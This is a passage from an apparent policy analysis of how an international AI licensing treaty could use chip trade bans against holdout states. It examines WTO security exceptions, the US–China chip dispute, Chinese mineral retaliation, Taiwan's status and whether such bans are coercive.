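The first heading covers fissionable materials whoever buys them, so nuclear suppliers could refuse uranium to India for decades without having to show an emergency or prove that the fuel was going to its army. The chemical convention's ban on sending nerve agents to non-parties fits the second heading easily, because nerve agents are implements of war. Its ban on Schedule 2 chemicals fits less naturally, because it also stops sales of flame retardant to ordinary factories in Israel. Rautenbach and Kumar discuss the convention's relation to WTO law without citing the security exception. They point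 instead to the convention's preamble, which expresses a desire to promote free trade in chemicals. The trade at stake has probably been too small for anyone to test whether the exception applies.

No heading in the security exception mentions computing. WTO members could adopt a binding interpretation that treats frontier AI hardware like arms, but three-quarters of them would have to support it. The treaty's parties would therefore have to win over nearly as many governments as they would for a waiver.

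### A ban on a friendly state that has not joined

Suppose that Brazil stays outside the treaty because its congress will not pay for a regulator. It has good relations with the parties, its army does not threaten them, and they still buy its soybeans and sell it aircraft. The security exception's nuclear heading would not apply, and its military heading would cover only a few buyers. The parties would therefore have to show an emergency in international relations, and the WTO panel in the Hong Kong case found no such emergency even though relations there were much worse.

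The parties might argue that AI itself is the emergency. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2022) asks how the steel cases would have gone if the United States had named an emergency other than excess steel. A model that could help attack power grids is much closer to a defence concern than surplus steel is. If an unlicensed model had just caused a disaster, a panel might well accept that the world was in crisis, and it would then have little say over how governments responded.

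Without such an event, the argument has two weaknesses. An emergency in international relations is a situation between governments, but the treaty's parties would be worried about what a company might build. An emergency is also temporary, or at least unexpected. The 2019 panel quoted a dictionary that defines it as a situation that "arises unexpectedly and requires urgent action". The parties would be using the word for a permanent risk they had spent years negotiating about.

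The treaty's parties could instead rely on an emergency in their relations with another country. Russia restricted goods in transit to Kazakhstan, with which it had no dispute, and the panel still excused the restrictions. In the steel cases, USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* also stressed that the clause's only test is when a government acted. If relations with China amounted to an emergency, the parties could restrict chip sales to Brazil on the ground that buyers there might pass the chips on. That would justify asking Brazil to police resales, but it would hardly justify cutting Brazil off for failing to license its own laboratories.

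Trager and colleagues cite the emergency and UN clauses in support of their plan, and quote the words about what a government considers necessary. In discussing the security exception, they do not address what emergency a peaceful state creates by staying out of a treaty, although all five rulings on American measures were decided under the emergency clause and went against the United States.

The security exception is strongest against rival states, which a ban is least likely to persuade. A ban has the best chance of moving a government that depends on imported chips, wants nothing from AI that the treaty forbids, and trusts the parties to restore its chip supply if it joins. A rival with its own chip industry is much less likely to give way. Most of the states that a universal treaty would need are friendly, and to ban trade with them the parties would have to rely on the exception for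 protecting life, which requires them to keep trading with any state that follows equivalent rules.

### A ban that the Security Council orders

Paragraph (c) would cover a ban on trade with any state, friendly or not, if the Security Council had ordered the ban. Under the UN Charter, members must carry out the council's binding decisions, and this duty prevails over their duties under other treaties. A panel could still check whether the duty existed, because paragraph (c) lacks the words "which it considers". A resolution that only encouraged states to restrict chip sales would probably not be enough. A certificate from the IAIO that Trager and colleagues propose would probably not be enough either, because the Charter does not oblige anyone to follow it.

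The UN Security Council has made general rules on dangerous goods, in Resolution 1540, though that resolution does not single out states that have stayed outside a treaty. A similar resolution could require every state to refuse large shipments of AI chips to places without a licensing system. But the United States, China and Russia could each veto it, and each could be a holdout or have an ally that is one. If all three agreed, the council could order states to license frontier AI directly, as it ordered them to pass export laws in Resolution 1540. The trade ban would then enforce a duty that already bound every state.

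### China's complaint about American chip controls

The case closest to testing these arguments for AI has barely moved. On 12 December 2022, two months after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, China asked for consultations at the WTO, the compulsory first stage of a dispute. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists China's claims, which involve the GATT rules on equal treatment and export restrictions that a treaty ban would also break, along with rules on publishing and administering trade laws, investment, patents and the regulation of services. According to Kanth (2022), in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, China accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far.

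Taiwan asked to join the talks because of its large chip industry. In her letter accepting the request, the American ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), repeated that national security issues are "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement". The United States applied this view to both goods and services, citing Article XXI and Article XIV bis.

China could have asked for a panel after 60 days but does not appear to have done so. USTR lists the case as pending, with no entries after February 2023. China has not explained why, but one likely reason is that winning would have had no legal effect and losing would have given every chip-exporting government a precedent. China also had faster ways to respond. In August 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips.

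China's own earlier statements might also have been awkward for it. As a third party in the Russian case, it had urged the panel to use "extreme caution" and had referred to a member's "sole discretion" over its security interests. The European Union, by contrast, told the same panel that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact that panels can fully review. If China or Brazil challenged a European ban on sales of lithography machines, the Union would have to defend the ban under the strict test it had recommended.

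### What a ruling would change

A panel's report becomes binding when WTO members adopt it, which happens almost automatically unless one side appeals. An appeal blocks adoption until the Appellate Body rules, and because all its seats are vacant, the appeal lasts indefinitely. According to the WTO's annual report, members promised in 2022 to have a fully working dispute settlement system by 2024. They missed that deadline, and the seats remain empty after trade ministers met again in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Filling them requires the consent of the United States, and would let judges again rule on the use of the security exception, which the United States says they may not do.

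Governments have used this gap to block security rulings. Saudi Arabia appealed six weeks after it lost, so members could not adopt the report, as antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020) explains. Saudi Arabia and Qatar later made peace and dropped the case. The United States appealed the steel, aluminium and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023 and kept its measures. Of the security rulings so far, only the one that Russia won has become binding. When China filed its chip complaint, SupplyChainBrain's *China Tries to Push Back on US Chip Sanctions With WTO Case* pointed out that Washington could in effect veto a defeat in the same way.

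So a friendly state that stayed out of the treaty might well win its case against an American chip ban and still get no chips. Without an adopted report, it could not ask the WTO for permission to retaliate, though it could retaliate anyway and cite the panel's findings as justification. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog doubted that Norway, Switzerland or Türkiye would do this after the steel rulings, and small importers of chips would have even more to fear from a trade fight with their suppliers.

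Large holdouts, by contrast, could retaliate. If the parties insisted that nobody may review a security measure, they could hardly object when a large holdout cut off their supply of rare earths or medicines and also cited security. The parties' exporters would then face losses that no court could limit, on top of the sales they had already lost to the ban.

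## Which states would hold out, and could the ban move them?

An AI licensing treaty would need the United States and China more than any other states, but a trade ban would put the least pressure on them. American companies design most of the chips that the ban would withhold, and China has spent years preparing to do without them. The ban would put more pressure on states that import all their chips, though many of those would also want something in return for joining.

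### The United States

For most of 2026 the US government rejected international rules on AI outright. In June Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. Nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration committing them to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

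Trump's position shifted a little in November. The day after he opposed "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, he said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when talks on them would start. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should control military AI was not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

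At home the administration relies on promises from companies. Six firms, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, have committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to hiring an outside auditor by the end of December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement. These promises fall well short of a licence, because a company that breaks them doesn't lose permission to train a model.

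Together, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory put great pressure on the US government, because Nvidia depends on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. If all three governments cut off supplies, American developers would keep the chips they had but could not add many more. TSMC's factories in Arizona and the American memory maker Micron would replace only part of the loss, and the Arizona factories also need Dutch machines.

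A threat to cut off trade with the United States would be hard to believe, because it is the coalition's largest customer. North American companies provided about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024. The United States could also retaliate. Three of the five largest makers of chip-making equipment are American, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea depend on their machines. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence, which matters more to them than any AI treaty.

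The United States could pressure coalition members one at a time, offering a better deal or threatening tariffs until one resumed sales. The coalition could agree in advance to punish any member that did so, but governments would have to fear the penalty more than losing American protection.

These governments have been moving closer to Washington. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which calls for coordinated action against "economic coercion" and disruption of supply chains. The partners were Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After signing this, the South Korean government would find it awkward to withhold memory chips from American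 companies until Congress passed a licensing law.

Domestic politics is more likely than the ban to change the American position. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a warning about losing control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If Congress adopted licensing, American developers would have a reason to want a treaty with a trade ban, which would stop unlicensed foreign rivals from undercutting them. American chemical companies had a similar reason to support the ozone treaty. The United States would then be a founder of the AI treaty, and the ban would fall on states that stayed out.

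### China's terms

China's government has said it could accept international oversight of AI if the United Nations provides the framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. At the Shenzhen summit Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

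None of these statements commits China to license its developers or admit foreign inspectors, but they suggest that China would reject a ban that an American-led group designed and applied to China. China probably objects to being the target, not to trade bans themselves, because it belongs to the ozone treaty and the chemical convention and applies their bans to non-parties. It might accept a similar clause in an AI treaty that it helped write.

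China's policy of self-sufficiency, which predates the American controls, weakens the ban's economic pull on it. In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits. Beijing's decision to hold up imports of Nvidia chips fits the same policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. That is probably right, though stopping China is harder than putting it at a disadvantage for staying out of the treaty.

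The United States is also offering China little. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" in the AI race. To win China over, a treaty would have to promise it chips that the American government currently wants to withhold.

### Retaliation with minerals

China could also try to get the ban lifted by hurting the parties. It has used its control of minerals this way since 2023, when it began to require licences to export gallium and germanium. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes most of the later steps.

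| Date | China's measure | What happened around it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | The United States had widened its chip controls the day before |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths | Trump had announced global tariffs; Ford later stopped a Chicago factory for about a week because it lacked magnets |
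| October 2025 | Extends the rare-earth controls | Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of the month |
| November 2025 | Suspends the October controls and the December 2024 ban for about a year | The United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to many subsidiaries |
| November 2026 | Extends the suspension of the October controls on 9 November, threatens countermeasures the following week, and extends the suspension of the December 2024 ban on 24 November; both now run into January 2027 | The United States restricted Chinese customers' access to rented chips on 16 November |

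China's minerals ban of December 2024 lasted nearly a year without getting Washington to lift the chip controls that had provoked it. China's rare-earth controls worked better, probably because car makers and many other manufacturers need rare-earth magnets. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China's export controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the trade war of 2025. It also gives estimates that China produced 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony in 2025.

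Retaliation gives China a second way to regain access to chips. A holdout that expects its retaliation to end the ban within a year will count only a year of losses, and may see no need to accept licences and inspections. The parties could reduce this risk by stockpiling minerals and paying for mines and refineries elsewhere before the ban began. Refineries take years to build, so the parties would have to start well before the treaty existed.

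Retaliation would also hurt China. After the American rule of November 2026, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that reimposing rare-earth controls would wreck the trade truce, and that Beijing should negotiate instead. China has not reimposed them so far. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China had already extended the rare-earth waivers by two months on 9 November, a week before the rule. On 24 November, after the rule, it also extended the suspension for gallium and the other banned minerals. But China kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users, so it can tighten supply again at short notice.

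### Taiwan

Taiwan would probably want to join an AI treaty, but it has no ordinary way to do so. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and most UN treaties are open only to states that the UN recognises. If an AI treaty treated Taiwan as an ordinary non-party, the parties would have to stop sending machines to the factories that make most of their advanced chips. Taiwan would also have no treaty duty to refuse orders from holdouts.

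The chemical convention makes no exception for Taiwan, so its ban on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties applies there. The ozone treaty was more flexible because it allowed trade with non-parties that were formally found to comply with its controls. Taiwan, though not a party, stopped making and importing CFCs in 1996, when rich members had to stop. But the exception covers any "State not party", so a formal finding in Taiwan's favour would have raised the question of whether it was a state, and China, a party since 1991, could have objected.

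Other agreements avoid that question. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory. It takes part as a "fishing entity" in the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western Pacific, under rules that let such an entity accept the treaty's obligations in writing. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors still check Taiwan's nuclear material under a 1971 agreement between the agency, Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan lost its place in the agency that year.

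An AI treaty could combine these methods by opening its compliance exception to "any state or separate customs territory", letting Taiwan accept the licensing and export rules in a written declaration, and providing for inspections in a separate agreement. Taiwan could then keep its supply of equipment and apply the ban itself. It would still lack a vote unless the treaty also gave one to territories.

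China has accepted Taiwan's presence in the WTO and the tuna commission under the name "Chinese Taipei", so it might accept it in an AI treaty too. But advanced chips matter far more to Beijing than tuna. If China were a founding member, it could demand that Taiwan's licences come under its own regulator, which Taipei would refuse. Informal groupings can include Taiwan more easily than a treaty can because they require less of their members. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan as participants in the initiative, and notes that critics object to its lack of binding commitments.

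### States that might host unlicensed developers

A government could try to attract AI developers that want to avoid licences, much as some small states attract companies that want to avoid tax. MIRI worries that parties could also secretly move research to such places, and that a few skilled researchers could make a large difference by moving there.

A chip ban would directly hurt this business, because a host needs imported chips to have anything to offer. But a country that already had 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of full speed, could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the example licensing threshold, in about three days. A run a thousand times larger would take about eight years. The ban could therefore keep a host from reaching the frontier but not stop runs just above the threshold. To stop those, the parties would have to reduce the host's existing stock of chips, which a trade ban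 can't do.

Rules on people and services would help fill that gap. MIRI's agreement would make it illegal for parties and their nationals to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. A licensing treaty could likewise forbid them to work on unlicensed frontier projects abroad. If the parties also refused AI services from such projects, the host's developers could not sell to most of their likely customers.

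The most likely hosts are probably also the easiest for the ban to move. They include the Gulf states and Singapore, which import their chips and want to become computing centres. The United Arab Emirates has already dropped Chinese suppliers to obtain American ones. It also signed the San Francisco Declaration, as did Qatar and Singapore, agreeing to work against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. These governments care more about chips than about any particular rule on training, and would probably accept licensing to keep them.

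That depends on the United States being a party. If it stayed outside and kept selling chips, the same interest would lead these states to stay outside too. Even as a party, the United States could make joining less valuable to them. On 20 November Trump said the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad. He did not explain how, and the statement conflicts with deals his administration has made in the Gulf. But if he followed through, a host that accepted licensing might still lose the American investment it had hoped to protect.

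### States with little AI industry

Most of the remaining states would lose little under the ban, since they buy few chips and can rent computing or download models. If they joined, they would have to write a licensing law and report to an agency. MIRI expects the smallest countries to hesitate most, because monitoring costs a lot relative to the size of their economies. The chemical convention gained many small members when its parties offered practical help, and the ozone treaty needed the Multilateral Fund to bring in most developing countries.

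Suppose imported AI chips are worth $50 million a year to a small state, it can replace 70% of them by renting, and the parties hold 95% of supply. Staying out would cost it about $14 million a year. If a regulator cost $20 million a year, the ban alone would not persuade the state to join, but adding members-only computing time worth $10 million a year would. For a state like this, a modest benefit could have as much effect as a much harsher ban.

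Developing countries already complain that others make the rules for AI without them. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent initiatives on AI governance. The same year the General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China that called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. A chip ban would deepen the complaint, because a country that has never trained a frontier model could lose its chip supply over risks that companies in rich countries created, and a licensing system run by those countries could protect their developers' lead.

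Proposals to share computing power are meant to answer this objection. Under MIRI's proposal, members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and richer parties would share the cost of compliance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that development banks or a dedicated fund could subsidise chips with built-in verification, starting with health systems, farming advice and schools. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have an international body set export quantities that take account of development needs as well as safety. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a fund of about $3 billion to build AI capacity in developing countries.

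These offers would give a state different degrees of independence. Access to a foreign cluster is cheap to provide, and the parties can monitor its use and cut it off, but the recipient would depend on them as much as before. Brookings, a Washington think tank, warns even rich middle powers that relying on American or Chinese AI could narrow their choices in defence, health and politics. Verified chips at home would give a government more control, but the parties would need inspectors there and could not easily recover the chips if the state left the treaty. A poor state might reasonably ask for both, starting with computing time while it trained a regulator.

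No government has committed to any of these plans as part of a licensing treaty. A holdout would have good reason to doubt promises of future aid, so the founders would do better to pay into a fund before the ban starts. The parties to the ozone treaty agreed on their fund in 1990, more than two years before their export ban took effect.

### Is the ban coercion?

Critics can fairly call the ban coercive, because it is meant to make states accept obligations they would otherwise refuse. Countries with few chips and little influence would feel this most, because they would mostly have to accept or refuse the terms, while richer states could bargain over them.

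International law gives this objection only limited support. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state joined because of the threat or use of force in breach of the UN Charter. In the 1969 negotiations, nineteen states, mostly from Africa and Asia, wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected, and the conference instead adopted a separate declaration that condemned such pressure but did not make treaties signed under it void. A state that joined an AI treaty to recover its chips would therefore be bound.

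The United States stopped its aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut the country's sugar quota by 90% in 1983 and imposed a full trade embargo in 1985. Nicaragua argued before the International Court of Justice that these measures were unlawful intervention in its affairs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court disagreed, saying that a state was "not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or some other legal duty required it to.

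That exception matters for AI because most possible holdouts are bound to the parties by the WTO agreements. The court also found that the embargo broke a comparable treaty, the 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries, and it rejected the American claim that the embargo was necessary for essential security. Under the ruling, a ban would therefore not be unlawful intervention, but it could still breach trade law.

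MIRI's agreement allows its parties to escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of hardware. They can take these steps against anyone who moves towards superintelligence, whether a party or not, but not against a state simply for refusing to sign. Still, a government that joined under threat of force could later claim that its consent was invalid. A licensing treaty would be less open to this claim if the only penalty for staying out were the loss of trade.

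A ban's design also affects how coercive it is. Refusing a state the chips needed to train an unlicensed model there protects people in the treaty's parties, while refusing it phone processors only makes life worse for people who have no say in the decision. The parties would have a better moral case if they withheld only what unlicensed development required, kept trading with any state that had equivalent rules, and gave small states a real part in writing the treaty's rules, though they would give up some pressure by doing so.

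### Would it create rival blocs?

A second objection is that excluded states would form their own bloc instead of joining. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* made this argument about the American chip rule of January 2025. It predicted that middle-ranking countries under the limits would gradually move away from Washington, build enough technology for some independence and turn to open-weight models. The administration dropped the rule before anyone could see whether this would happen.

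A rival bloc would struggle at first to supply enough AI chips. Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. Holdouts that made up a sixth of that market would want about 3% of the world total. If Huawei sent them half its output, they would get about 1% of the world total, and Huawei says it cannot yet meet demand at home. A rival bloc for AI models already partly exists, because Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models.

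Whether the ban splits the world therefore depends mainly on China. If China joined, excluded states would have nowhere to buy advanced chips and few sources of new open-weight models. If it stayed out, it would have more chips to export each year and more customers with a reason to buy them. Governments that had organised their hospitals and armies around Chinese systems would then find it expensive to switch back.

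Supporters of a ban can reply that the division has already begun. The United States decides alone who may buy its best chips, and it offers most of the restricted countries no standard they could meet to restore open sales. A treaty would at least publish a standard and apply it to everyone. This is a good reply if the United States would then sell to any state that met the standard. If it kept a separate blacklist, the treaty would add a second barrier.

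### Which founding members the ban would need

The table compares four possible founding groups. It assumes that each group applies the ban in full.

| Founders | What they could withhold | What holdouts could still get |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | EUV machines, most advanced processors and most memory | American models and rented computing |
| The same four and the United States | Nearly all AI chips and equipment, and American models | Chinese open-weight models and some Chinese chips |
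| United States and China | Most chip designs, frontier models and leading open-weight models | Nothing new at the frontier if suppliers elsewhere follow; machines and memory if they do not |
| All six | Nearly all the restricted goods and models | Smuggled chips and models that users already hold |

The first group has the machines, but it would face American retaliation and has shown no sign of wanting to act without Washington. Its members do have experience running export controls. Several take part in the four informal groups that coordinate controls on weapons technology. The United States was "until recently" a leading member of those four groups, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

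The second group is the smallest one whose chip ban could seriously affect most importers. It could also build on existing practice. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the American rule of November 2026. But this group would leave China as the largest holdout, with its own developers, its minerals and a reason to help the other holdouts.

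Scher and colleagues want both the United States and China as founders because they estimate that Chinese companies would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. They estimate that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. A licensing treaty requires less than a pause, so the pressure to defect would be weaker, but the United States and China would still have to restrain their own developers before either could gain much from restraining anyone else's.

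The six-member group would be the strongest and the hardest to assemble. China and the United States would each want proof that the other was licensing its developers honestly, and negotiators would have to settle Taiwan's place in the treaty before it opened for signature. If the other five had to start without China, they could publish the terms for it to join, including which chips it could buy and when sales would begin. They would also have to bind the United States to those terms, since it would be giving up the most.
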